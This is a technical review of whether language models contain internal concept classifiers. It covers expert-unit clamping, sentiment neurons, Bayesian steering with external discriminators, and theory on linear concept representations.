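# Concept classifiers inside language models, and the external discriminators used in their place

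## What it would mean for a language model to contain a concept classifier

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and produces new text by drawing from those probabilities one piece at a time. By default, it continues a prompt with whatever its training data make likely, but users often want a continuation with a particular property, such as being about birds or being more formal. Engineers can retrain the model for each property, which takes a lot of computation, or they can leave the model unchanged and adjust its probabilities as it writes. This adjustment requires an estimate of how likely a text is to have the property, and researchers disagree about where that estimate should come from. A second, separately trained network can supply it, or the language model may already compute it.

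### Models, concepts and measurements

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Repeatedly sampling a token from these probabilities and appending it produces a text. The model's probability for a whole text x, written p(x), is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each token in x given the tokens before it.

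Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state (or activation) at that layer. The hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. A single coordinate of a layer's output is called a unit, or neuron. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) counted 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model from OpenAI, or 11,520 in each of its 36 blocks.

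Concepts such as "about birds" have no mathematical definition, so experimenters define them by example. They collect sentences that have the property and sentences that lack it, and the concept is whatever separates the two sets. *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2022) used between 100 and 1,000 sentences of each kind per concept. The choice of negative examples affects what a detector has to distinguish. If the positive sentences all use "note" to mean a reminder and the negatives never contain the word, a detector can score perfectly by checking for "note". But if the negatives use "note" in its musical sense, the detector has to separate the two meanings.

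A concept classifier is anything that maps a text x to a score for the presence of concept c, ideally a probability p(c|x). Researchers usually look for one in a model by fitting a probe, a simple and generally linear classifier, to the hidden states. Suau and colleagues instead treat each unit as a classifier, without fitting a probe, and use its highest value anywhere in a sentence as the score for that sentence.

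Two measures then describe how well the scores rank positive sentences above negative ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive outscores a randomly chosen negative. For average precision, one finds the share of positives among the sentences ranked at or above each positive, then averages those shares. If two positives and two negatives are ranked positive, negative, positive, negative, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Average precision is the mean of 1/1 and 2/3, about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 on both measures. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 but an average precision close to the share of positives in the set, so interpreting average precision requires knowing that share.

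The question covers both detection and control. Steering changes a model's hidden states during generation to change what it writes. A common method adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the hidden state. The direction is often the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it. Clamping is a blunter method that holds chosen units at a fixed value whatever the input.

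Steering too hard ruins the prose, so experimenters also report perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to some reference model. A perplexity of 20 means that the reference model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but good writing can also have high perplexity. When *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) tested models on completing couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, the text from the unmodified GPT-2 Medium had a mean perplexity of 44, compared with 334 for Shakespeare's own lines.

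### From Bayes' rule to a product of experts

What a user wants is a sample from p(x|c), the distribution of texts given that they have the concept. What the model supplies is p(x). Bayes' rule connects them:

p(x|c) = p(c|x) · p(x) / p(c)

The denominator, p(c), is the same for every text, so dropping it doesn't affect comparisons between texts. This gives p(x|c) ∝ p(c|x) p(x), where ∝ means "proportional to". The missing factor, p(c|x), is a concept classifier.

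Models write token by token, so the rule has to work that way too. Let s be the text so far and w a candidate for the next token. The probability that w comes next and that the text has the concept can be factored in two ways: as p(c|s,w) · p(w|s), or as p(w|s,c) · p(c|s). Setting the two equal gives

p(w|s,c) = p(c|s,w) · p(w|s) / p(c|s)

One multiplies the model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's estimate with that token included, then rescales the results to sum to one. Over a whole text, the intermediate classifier terms cancel, which leaves the first formula. The concept c is a property of the finished text, but the classifier has to work from a prefix, so Yang and Klein train theirs on every prefix of each example, using the label of the completed text.

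The product form can be interpreted as a product of experts. Hinton's *Products of Experts* (1999) proposed combining several probability models of the same data by multiplying their probabilities and renormalising. The result can be sharper than any of the individual distributions, because an item needs a reasonably high probability under every model. The more familiar method, a mixture, averages the models and produces a vaguer distribution. In Hinton's example for sentences, one expert checks that tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number, so a sentence that fails either test is improbable.

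In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) interpreted Hinton's idea as p(c|x) p(x) for images, and Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) extended this reading to text in *Plug and Play Language Models*. Hinton himself was not writing about p(c|x) p(x). The factor p(c|x) supplies the concept, while p(x) keeps the result looking like a real picture or sentence. Without p(x), as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a search can land on unrecognisable images that the classifier labels with confidence. Something similar can happen with text. When Suau and colleagues clamped the 60 units of GPT-2 Large that best detect the concept "bird", the continuation of "Once upon a time" mentioned an invasion of house sparrows. With 200 units clamped, the continuation degenerated into the word "bird" repeated over and over.

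The factors in the formula also don't have to be probabilities. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, notes that an expert's output only has to be positive. A discriminator with badly calibrated scores therefore still gives a usable product, although that product is no longer p(x|c).

### One word by two routes

Suppose that the text so far leaves its topic open, with a probability of 0.2 that it is about birds. In bird text the next word is "sparrow" with probability 0.10, and in other text with probability 0.001. The model's overall probability for "sparrow" is then 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0208. (These numbers, and those for the two comparison words below, are invented.)

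An external discriminator, a classifier with trained parameters of its own, takes the first route. It reads the text with "sparrow" appended and, if it is accurate, returns 0.02/0.0208, or about 0.96. Multiplying and rescaling gives the probability of each word in bird text:

| Next word | Model's probability | p(bird) after the word | Product | Product divided by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 0.0208 | 0.96 | 0.0200 | 0.10 |
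| the | 0.0500 | 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.05 |
| invoice | 0.00162 | 0.012 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

"Sparrow" becomes almost five times as likely, "the" stays as likely as before because it is no evidence for or against the concept, and the probability of "invoice" falls almost to zero. The divisor, 0.2, is the sum of the product column over the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't have to be supplied separately.

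The second route needs no discriminator. Suppose the model itself computes 0.0208 using the sum above, so that it represents p(bird) = 0.2 internally and uses that number to weight two sets of word probabilities. We can then set the number to 1, and the sum becomes 1 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.001, which is again 0.10.

The agreement rests on the assumption that, given the topic, the next word does not depend on the rest of the context. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) makes the same assumption in its account of prompting and steering, where the context affects the output only by changing the probabilities of hidden concepts. This is not literally true of language. Even when the topic is birds, "sparrows" is much more likely than "sparrow" after "a flock of". Bayes' rule still works, because both of its factors take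 the whole context into account. The internal route works only if the edit changes the weight on "bird" and leaves everything else in the hidden states, such as grammar, unchanged. That is a weaker requirement than full independence, but it is still a substantive claim about how a network is organised.

The equality can also fail in real models for other reasons. According to Bigelow and colleagues, steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a concept, and stronger steering adds more, so no finite strength sets the probability to 1. In the example, the odds of "bird" start at 1 to 4. Steering that multiplies them by 100, as reading the word "sparrow" does, brings them to 25 to 1 and the probability of "sparrow" to about 0.096. Reaching exactly 0.10 would take infinitely strong steering, and long before that the hidden state leaves the region where the account applies. Bigelow and colleagues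 saw this relation fail at large strengths, and in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, their steering had no clear effect at any strength. Later layers may also reverse an edit. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a model at many layers because a trial had shown that it could undo a change made at only one. The external route is also inexact, since a trained discriminator only approximates p(c|s,w), and Yang and Klein apply theirs to just the 200 most probable next tokens for speed.

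### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The second route took a good deal for granted about what goes on inside the model. Spelled out, "the model contains a concept classifier" can mean any of four things:

1. An experimenter can read the concept from the model's hidden states.
2. The hidden states represent the probability of the concept, so that 0.2 and 0.96 look different.
3. The model uses that representation when it generates text.
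4. The representation is good enough to replace a separately trained discriminator.

People switch without noticing between what a model does and what an observer can read from it. Suau and colleagues, for instance, define expert units as the neurons that contribute to the model's internal p(c|x), but identify them by how well their responses predict the concept in a set of sentences.

Readability is the easiest of the four to establish, since it only requires a probe that scores well on sentences it was not fitted to. It is not guaranteed, though. In the couplet experiment, Yang and Klein also tried the method of Dathathri and colleagues, which uses small classifiers on the hidden states of GPT-2 Medium's last layer. The classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, and none of the resulting couplets met the requirements. Yang and Klein suspect that the information is hard to extract from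 that layer. It may well be easier to extract from another.

Average precision and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so a unit can rank every bird sentence above every other sentence without its scores being usable as probabilities. To show that a model tracks a probability, an experimenter needs to know the correct probability. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. They found that a linear map from the activations could recover the correct distribution over those states given the tokens so far. Jerpelea moved closer to ordinary language by planting a hidden variable with eight values in natural-looking text and training a small transformer on the result. A linear map from the transformer's activations accounted for 49% of the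 variance in the ideal probabilities. It picked the active value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an observer with full knowledge of the process. The transformer therefore represented the planted variable, but noisily. Good prediction alone would not have shown this, because, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out, a model might predict such sequences well by a rule of thumb that uses only the last few tokens.

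Whether generation uses the representation is a causal question, so probing cannot settle it. The test is to change the representation and see whether the text changes. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, includes use among three criteria for saying that part of a network represents a property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates this criterion as a requirement that the system perform its task using the information its activations carry about the property. Harding also requires that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property, a condition that the 2025 paper rejects.

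Whether a classifier inside the model can replace an external discriminator is a practical question, and the answer may vary by concept. A model might use a rough estimate of "about birds" in everything it writes and still not help someone who wants iambic pentameter. Conversely, a classifier that reads hidden states can guide generation well even if the model doesn't use the quantity it reads.

The three positions in the debate differ over these claims. On the internal view, put forward by Suau and colleagues, a transformer trained on text already contains p(c|x) and uses it when writing, so control should need no added network. On the external view, it is better to train a separate classifier and combine it with the model, whatever the model does internally. Yang and Klein put this into practice, as did Dathathri and colleagues with a smaller added part. On the sceptical view, many concepts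 can be read from hidden states, but without evidence from interventions, this does not show that the model uses them.

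## The case that the classifier is already inside

The internal view has a forerunner from before transformers became the standard language models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time and carries a running summary forward, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had a single layer of 4,096 units and was trained only to predict the next byte, usually one character in English, without sentiment labels. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear sentiment classifier to the units, they noticed that one unit tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on that unit correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

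They could also use the unit to control the sentiment of the text the network wrote. With its value fixed at 1, the network produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about blank packages and broken products. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a blog post on the result, tracks the unit's value character by character. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" carries no sentiment. The unit seems to hold a running estimate of sentiment, which is desirable in a concept classifier that guides writing.

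*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) showed that information about sentiment was spread widely through the network, although one unit happened to summarise it well. Radford and colleagues had inferred that this unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs and refitted the classifier, accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on a smaller set of film reviews it rose slightly. They also drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units, and most gave a better classifier than the sentiment unit alone. However, they removed the unit only from the classifier, not from the network as it wrote, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that fixing the unit changes the reviews the network writes.

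### The self-conditioning hypothesis

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff extended the idea from one concept in a recurrent network to any concept in a transformer. They hypothesise that the factor p(c|x), which external methods add to the model, already operates inside it, and that each unit that detects the concept contributes some of the evidence.

Suau and colleagues argue that detecting a concept in the input should affect the output, because a model's own text becomes its input. Words related to football are more likely after a passage about football, so the model must somehow detect the topic and use it in its predictions. If particular units do this, then setting them to the values they have in football text should make the model continue any prompt as if it came after a passage about football. They call this self-conditioning because the condition comes from the model's own knowledge.

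If the hypothesis is correct, some units should detect concepts very well. Clamping more of these units should make the concept more prominent in the text, until p(c|x) overwhelms p(x) and the text becomes incoherent. A concept that no unit detects well should be hard to induce.

### Finding the units and clamping them

The procedure needs no gradients and no added parameters:

1. Collect the positive and negative sentences, 100 to 1,000 of each.
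2. Run every sentence through the model and record each unit's highest value over the tokens of the sentence.
3. Use those values as scores, compute each unit's average precision, and rank all the units.
4. During generation, clamp the top k units to their mean recorded value on the positive sentences.

The sentences come from OneSec, a collection of Wikipedia sentences in which one keyword carries a label for its sense in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The units are the outputs of four linear layers in each block of the transformer. Taking the maximum over tokens, or max-pooling, gives one score per unit however long the sentence is. In symbols, if z(m,i,t) is the value of unit m on token t of sentence i, then

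u(m,i) = max over t of z(m,i,t)

and the clamp value for unit m is the mean of u(m,i) over the positive sentences. The number of clamped units, k, sets the strength. (In the 2020 paper, Suau and colleagues describe the clamp value as a median.)

This clamp is strong because it holds the unit at its average peak value on every token. In an invented example, a bird-detecting unit takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.5 on the five words of "I saw a sparrow today". Its average is 0.8, but max-pooling records 3.0. If the unit peaks at about the same height in other bird sentences, the clamp value will also be about 3.0. The unit then behaves on "I", "saw" and "a" as it normally would only on "sparrow". *Whispering Experts* (2024), which adapts the method to reduce toxic language, describes the clamp value as the unit's mean maximum activation when the concept is present.

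Suau and colleagues say that the clamp simulates the presence of the concept in the input. But clamping several dozen units simulates a text in which every token is as bird-like as the most bird-like word of a normal sentence, and no such text exists. The clamped units also stop carrying any information about where in the sentence the bird was mentioned. This may be partly why the model ends up repeating "bird", although the experiments didn't compare the clamp with a gentler one.

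What a unit appears to detect also depends on how a sentence is reduced to a single value. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) keeps the ranking by average precision but reads each unit only at the last token. Donnelly and Roegiest found that this kind of reading can be distorted by a single final word. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in the smaller set, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17% for a classifier that used the network's final state, while one that averaged over the whole text held up. Max-pooling doesn't favour the end of the text, but one strong word anywhere is enough to give the whole sentence a high score.

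### How many concepts have an expert unit

In 2020, Suau and colleagues applied the ranking to 1,641 concepts in ten models. There were 1,344 "sense" concepts, like the easier version of "note", whose negative sentences lack the keyword. The other 297 were "homograph" concepts, whose negative sentences use the keyword with a different meaning. Three of the models belonged to the GPT-2 family. The rest, including several versions of BERT and RoBERTa, learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

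Good detectors were common for sense concepts and rare for homographs. In RoBERTa Large, almost every sense concept had at least one unit with an average precision above 0.90. The median sense concept had only 7 units, out of 221,184, with an average precision of at least 0.95. This is the strongest evidence in the survey that detection is concentrated in particular units. However, RoBERTa doesn't write text from left to right, so this result cannot show that a generating model uses such units.

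The results for GPT-2 Large give a sense of the range:

| Concept | Negative sentences | Average precision of the best unit |
|---|---|---|
| elevator | lack the word | 0.9999 |
| bird | lack the word | 0.9995 |
| work (one sense) | lack the word | 0.8508 |
| lead, the metal | "lead" as an advantage in a race | 0.9911 |
| market, the customers for a product | "market" as commercial activity | 0.5240 |
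| surprise (one sense) | another sense of "surprise" | 0.2936 |

Only 28 of the 297 homographs had a unit that reached 0.95, and more than a third had none that reached 0.70. (Chance on this measure can be well below 0.5.)

Suau and colleagues picked the best of 414,720 units and scored it on the same sentences they used to pick it, so luck could have raised the scores. A rough calculation that treats the units as independent suggests that, even if none of them had anything to do with the concept, the best would score about 0.7 on 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, the smallest set the survey allowed. Luck therefore cannot explain the 0.9995 for "bird", or the many other sense concepts above 0.95. It could explain some of the weaker homograph scores, but only testing on new sentences would show which.

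Different concepts can share expert units. Suau and colleagues took the top 1% of units for each concept in RoBERTa Large and measured the overlap between concepts, dividing the number of units in both groups by the number in either. "Chair", in the sense of a seat, had an overlap of 0.458 with "table", so they share about 63% of their top units, compared with about 1% for two random groups of that size. "Chair" as a professorship overlapped most with "fellow" and "director" among the other words, so the overlaps follow meaning and not just spelling. This sharing also explains some of the failures, such as the two senses of "market", which had an overlap of 0.353 and which no single unit in RoBERTa Large separated well.

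The survey's other main result relates expert units to a model's general ability. For each model, Suau and colleagues calculated the share of concepts that had at least one unit above a threshold, then compared it with published results on GLUE and SQuAD, two sets of language-understanding tests. Averaged over 17 measures, the share of concepts accounted for 83.3% of the variance in test scores (r² = 0.833), compared with 40.8% for model size. But each correlation used at most five models, and Suau and colleagues chose the thresholds, 0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homographs, to maximize the correlation. Different selections of tasks led to nearly the same thresholds, but the models were the same every time, so this is little evidence that the relation would hold for a new model. None of the models was a GPT-2, so the result has no direct bearing on how models write.

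Within the GPT-2 family, the number of sense concepts that passed the 0.997 threshold grew from 24 in the smallest model to 202 in GPT-2 Large. This fits the idea that better language models develop cleaner detectors. But GPT-2 Large also has five times as many units to choose from, which by itself would raise the score of the best unit.

### Writing with the units held on

The argument that GPT-2 uses these units to generate text, rather than only to detect concepts, rests on what it writes when an experimenter clamps them. The "bird" samples from GPT-2 Large roughly fit the hypothesis. With 40 units clamped, the text was still about treasures and a horse. Sparrows appeared at 60, and at 80 the model wrote of ancestors who "rode about on chicken-like air wings". By 200 units, fewer than one in 2,000 of the total, the text had collapsed. The useful range looks narrow, since the sentence about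 sparrows was already losing its grammar.

The word "lead" is a harder test, because a method that only made the keyword more likely would not distinguish its senses. With 50 units clamped for the sense of an advantage in a race, the text described someone who would "always start at the front" and a competitor on the podium. With 100 units clamped for the metal, it mentioned nickel, zinc and copper. Neither sample contains the word "lead". Similarly, with units clamped for "elevator", the model continued a story about unicorns with scientists who rose a few hundred feet into the air and dropped back to the ground. These samples are the best evidence that the clamped units represent something closer to meaning than to spelling. However, "lead" was an unusually favourable choice, because only four of the 297 homographs had a better detector in GPT-2 Large.

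The failures also fit the prediction that the quality of the detectors limits the amount of control. For the sense of "work" in the table above, the best unit scored only 0.8508. With 40 units clamped, the text had no clear connection to the concept. With 70 the grammar was breaking down, and with 100 the model mostly repeated "work". "Smoke", "gold" and "retirement" all have units above 0.998, and clamping 60 units for each gave readable text containing the concept. However, this comparison covers only a handful of concepts, with one sample shown for each setting.

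The two papers' examples are also not independent, because Suau and colleagues reprinted the 2020 samples for "bird" and "lead" in their 2022 paper. Neither paper reports how often a clamped model produces the intended concept across the 1,641 concepts, so readers can see that the method sometimes works but not how reliably.

Suau and colleagues tested the ranking numerically in the 2022 paper. If average precision identifies the units that matter for generation, the top 30 should have more effect than 30 units from lower down the list. They clamped the top 30 units for "man" after the prompt "The nurse said that", and measured the probability that the model continued with "he". They repeated this with the units ranked 31 to 60, 61 to 90 and so on, and with ten random groups of 30. They did the same for "woman" and "she" after "The doctor said that". In both cases the top 30 gave the highest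 probability, and the effect tended to be smaller for lower-ranked groups.

This comparison supports the internal view better than any single sample of text, because the random groups show that clamping an arbitrary set of 30 units is not enough. But it covers only two prompts and two closely related concepts. The effect also didn't decline smoothly with rank. It rose again at ranks 121 to 150 for "man" and at ranks 91 to 120 for "woman". Suau and colleagues suggest that the top 30 may be missing some good units, or that one should consider units jointly.

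### Counting the units needed to balance "he" and "she"

The largest experiment in the 2022 paper used the number of clamped units to measure gender bias. Suau and colleagues combined 61 occupations with 17 templates, such as "The [occupation] said that", to make 1,037 prompts. GPT-2 Medium is much more likely to write "he" after some of them and "she" after others. For each prompt, they clamped more and more units for "woman" or "man" and generated 100 continuations at each level. They looked for the number of units that produced parity, where the model was as likely to write "she" or "her" as "he" or "his".

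Reaching parity took a median of only about 15 units for "woman" and about 4 for "man", out of more than 220,000. Prompts where the model's initial preference was stronger tended to require more units. Sixteen prompts required more than 20 units for "man", and 15 of them were about nurses. For "woman", the prompts that required more than 20 included ones about warriors, priests, saints, cops and footballers.

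Suau and colleagues averaged the results by occupation and correlated the number of units needed for parity with the initial bias, which is the probability of "she" or "her" minus the probability of "he" or "his". The correlation was −0.806 for "woman" and 0.650 for "man". The signs differ because a low value means the model favours "he", so parity requires more "woman" units, while a high value means it requires more "man" units. Squaring the correlations shows that the initial bias accounts for about 65% of the variation in unit numbers between occupations for "woman" and 42% for "man".

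On the internal view, this is how the units should behave if each adds a similar amount of evidence to p(c|x). A model that starts further from "she" needs more evidence to get there, so it should need more units. The result also agrees with Bigelow and colleagues' later account, in which steering adds to the log odds of a concept.

But many other mechanisms would produce the same pattern. Any method that pushes the output towards "she" in steady steps needs more steps when it starts further away, whether or not the push comes from the model's own classifier. In the same experiment, an external discriminator also showed a strong correlation for "woman", though none for "man". The correlation is therefore only weak evidence for self-conditioning. Suau and colleagues give more weight to the fluency of the text. Their method reached parity at a lower perplexity than two external methods, and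 they suggest this might be because it uses the model's natural mechanism.

Clamping the units also changed more than the pronoun. With 30 "woman" units held on, GPT-2 continued "The warrior desired that" with "she could be with her lover" and "she may be able to bear children". Both sentences are grammatical and use the intended pronoun, which is how Suau and colleagues present them. They also show that the concept "woman", as the units capture it, includes associations that someone trying to correct a bias would not want.

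### One unit at a time

Suau and colleagues score each unit separately and then clamp the best ones together, as if the units were independent. This keeps the search manageable, because GPT-2 Large has about 10¹³⁶ possible groups of 30 units, but it can miss a group that works only in combination. To recognise "lead" as a metal, for example, a model could use one unit that responds to the word "lead" and another that responds to text about metals. Neither would separate the two senses of "lead" perfectly, because the first responds to both and the second may respond to sentences about racing medals, but together they could do much better. Suau and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper that homographs may need a set of units.

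Treating units independently causes a second problem when they are clamped. The procedure computes each unit's typical value separately, so the values may never occur together in real text, even if each is normal by itself. The top 30 units could also contain many near-copies of one signal. Suau and colleagues suggest that studying units jointly might improve control and extend it to more abstract concepts, such as poetry or formal style. Their demonstrations cover only topics, word senses and gender. They also report that setting expert units to zero did not remove a concept, which fits poorly with the theory that the model relies on those units.

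Others have since used the ranking, mostly to find units to study. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) extends the OneSec sentences to several languages and compares which units detect the same concept in each. *ExpertLens* (2025) uses the method partly because it can distinguish senses of a word, such as "apple" the fruit and "apple" the company, although the 2020 survey found single units that do this well for only a minority of words.

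*Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025) tests generation beyond GPT-2, in Bloom-7B, a multilingual model roughly nine times the size of GPT-2 Large. The concepts are languages, such as German or Japanese, and the experimenters clamped the units that best detect each one. For almost every target language, the model became more likely to write in that language, and perplexity rose as they clamped more units. The basic effect therefore also occurs outside GPT-2. However, a language is an easier target than "bird". Nearly every word of a German sentence is recognisably German, so keeping a unit near its peak from the first token to the last is much closer to its normal activity in German text.

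## Why learning to predict text might produce concept probabilities

The clamping experiments suggest that certain units affect what a model writes, but they don't explain why a model trained only to predict the next token would have a concept classifier. The theoretical argument for one starts from how text comes about. Suppose that hidden variables z, such as topic, mood and language, determine both the words so far, x, and the next word, y. The best possible prediction is then

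p(y|x) = Σ p(y|z) p(z|x), summed over all values of z

Here p(y|z) is the probability of the word y given a combination of concepts z, and p(z|x), the concept classifier, is the probability of that combination given the context x. This is the same sum as in the sparrow example. Training pushes the model towards the correct p(y|x), so a good predictor must at least behave as if it weighted concepts by their probabilities.

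A model can behave that way without a separate classifier. The equation holds for any z that captures everything in the context that matters for the next word. If z is the next word itself, then p(z|x) is just the next-word distribution and the equation is trivial. A huge table listing the right distribution for every context would also satisfy the equation without computing the probability of any concept. The argument is therefore incomplete without a further fact about how networks store what they learn.

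Several papers find one in the last step of the computation. A language model turns its final hidden state, f(x), into probabilities by comparing it with a fixed output vector g(y) for each token:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Here the dot is an inner product, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. For any two tokens, Z(x) cancels and

log p(y₁|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

So the log ratio of two tokens' probabilities is a linear function of the hidden state. If that ratio depends on a concept in a simple way, the hidden state has to represent the concept in a simple way too.

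### Why concepts become directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest version of this idea, in which every concept is binary and each token corresponds to exactly one combination of concept values. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" shows that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female, and "king" and "queen" differ only in sex. The probability of "king" divided by the probability of "queen" is therefore the odds that the ruler is male.

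They give two reasons why a concept such as sex should correspond to a single direction. The first applies when the concepts are independent and the model has learned the correct odds. Every context that leaves the sex open then gives the same odds of male to female for every pair of words that differ only in sex. The vectors g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) therefore have the same inner product with the vector of every such context, so they are parallel, apart from any component orthogonal to all of these context vectors.

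Independence is a strict requirement. The other reason relies instead on how networks learn. When a context determines a concept's value, words with a different value should have probability zero, and the model can only approach zero by making its inner products ever larger. This part of training amounts to a two-class classification problem, in which gradient descent converges on the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. For a simplified version of the problem, Jiang and colleagues prove that the difference vectors for all word pairs converge on the same direction, as does the difference between the corresponding contexts.

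Their simulations agree with the theory. With three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. They also tested Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on passages from books in French and Spanish. The average difference between the French and Spanish passages lined up better with the difference between French and Spanish words than with unrelated word-level concepts, although the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

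This explains why a concept might have a direction, but not why the position along it would measure a probability. In the independence result, the context either settles whether the concept applies or leaves it at its base rate. In the gradient descent result, only contexts that settle it matter, so neither result covers a context that makes a concept 70% likely.

### The log-posterior theorem

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to derive concept probabilities. They allow concepts to have any number of values and to depend on each other in any way, and they don't assume that a single token reveals them. They conclude that the final hidden state is approximately a linear function of the vector of log probabilities log p(z|x), which has one entry for each combination z of concept values, given the text x.

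The number of combinations is a problem, since twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 of them. The probability of "about birds" is the sum of the probabilities of half of these combinations. The log of a sum is not a linear function of the logs of its terms, so a linear map from the combinations' log probabilities can't in general give log p(bird|x).

A later paper by an overlapping team, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, replaces the combinations with individual concepts. Its central theorem states that

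f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁|x), …, log p(zₙ|x)] + b

where each log p(zᵢ|x) stands for the log-probabilities of all the values of one concept, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Diversity: the tokens' output vectors are varied enough that the differences between them span the whole space of hidden states.
2. Informational sufficiency: the context almost settles every concept, so the entropy of z given x approaches zero.
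3. Regularity: any two tokens, considered without their context, imply nearly the same distribution over concepts. The gap between these distributions must also shrink fast enough as contexts become more decisive.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the following for every z:

log p(y|x) = log p(z|x) + log p(y|z) − log p(z|x,y)

The left side doesn't involve z, so one can average the right side over z with any weights. The proof uses p(z|y). Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y₀ gives

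f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = Σ [p(z|y₁) − p(z|y₀)] log p(z|x) + constant − remainder

The constant doesn't depend on the context, and the remainder collects the terms in log p(z|x,y). Under the diversity condition, there are enough tokens to repeat this step once for each coordinate of the hidden state and solve for f(x). The informational sufficiency condition then lets us move from combinations of concepts to individual ones. When the context almost determines the concepts, little dependence between them is left, so the log-probability of a combination is roughly the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts.

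The proof has a gap in the step that should show that the remainder vanishes. Liu and colleagues use a lemma for this step, but it shows that the sum over log p(z|x) goes to zero. That sum is the term that carries the concept, while the remainder contains log p(z|x,y) instead. If the same reasoning also covers the remainder, both terms vanish, and the formula holds only because f(x) approaches a constant. The theorem requires the remainder to become small compared with the sum, which the lemma doesn't show.

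### What the formula implies for graded probabilities

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of all text is about football. The word "goal" has probability 0.02 in football text and 0.001 elsewhere, while "the" has probability 0.05 in both. The table compares the exact log ratio of the two words' probabilities with the theorem's formula, which leaves out the remainder. The formula's constant is chosen so that the two agree when the probability of football is 0.5.

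| p(football) given the context | Log odds of football | Exact log ratio of "goal" to "the" | Log ratio from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | −2.85 | −2.55 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.56 | −1.56 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −1.02 | −0.57 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −0.93 | 0.52 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | −0.92 | 2.61 |

The formula is a fair approximation while the topic is in doubt, but it fails badly once the context nearly settles the topic, which is where the theorem is supposed to apply. Raising the probability of football from 99% to 99.99% doubles its log odds but hardly changes the ideal prediction, because "goal" can't become more likely than it is in text that is certainly about football. A perfect predictor therefore doesn't need to distinguish these two contexts to choose the next word.

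There is a simple rule behind the table. For a binary concept, the log ratio between two words changes with the log odds of the concept at a rate of

p(concept | x, y₁) − p(concept | x, y₀)

This is the difference between the concept's probability after one word and its probability after the other. For "goal" and "the" it is 0.45 in an undecided context and almost zero in a settled one. For "king" and "queen" it is always 1, because either word settles whether the concept applies. In that case the log odds of the concept appear directly in the hidden state, including the intermediate values.

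The argument for graded log-probabilities is strongest when the next word could reveal the concept. Jiang and colleagues assume something close to this. Regularity is nearly the opposite condition, because it requires that words carry little information about concepts. As with clamping, the language a text is written in is a better candidate for graded log-probabilities than a topic such as birds.

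To support informational sufficiency, Liu and colleagues fitted probes for 27 concepts to the final hidden states of Pythia, a family of research models. In the 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameter versions, the uncertainty left in the probes' predictions was mostly below 0.15 bits, which corresponds to about 98% confidence. But the inputs were words such as "accept" and "accepts", which directly display the concept, in this case a verb ending. The theorem requires the context to settle every concept at once, and a passage of real text can leave many open, such as whether its narrator is reliable.

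### A mixture of concepts is not a set of expert units

Even if the formula were exact, it would only weakly support the claim that individual units detect concepts. Each coordinate of the hidden state would be a sum of the log-probabilities of all the concepts, weighted by one row of the matrix A. A unit would be a bird detector only if nearly all the other weights in its row were zero, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

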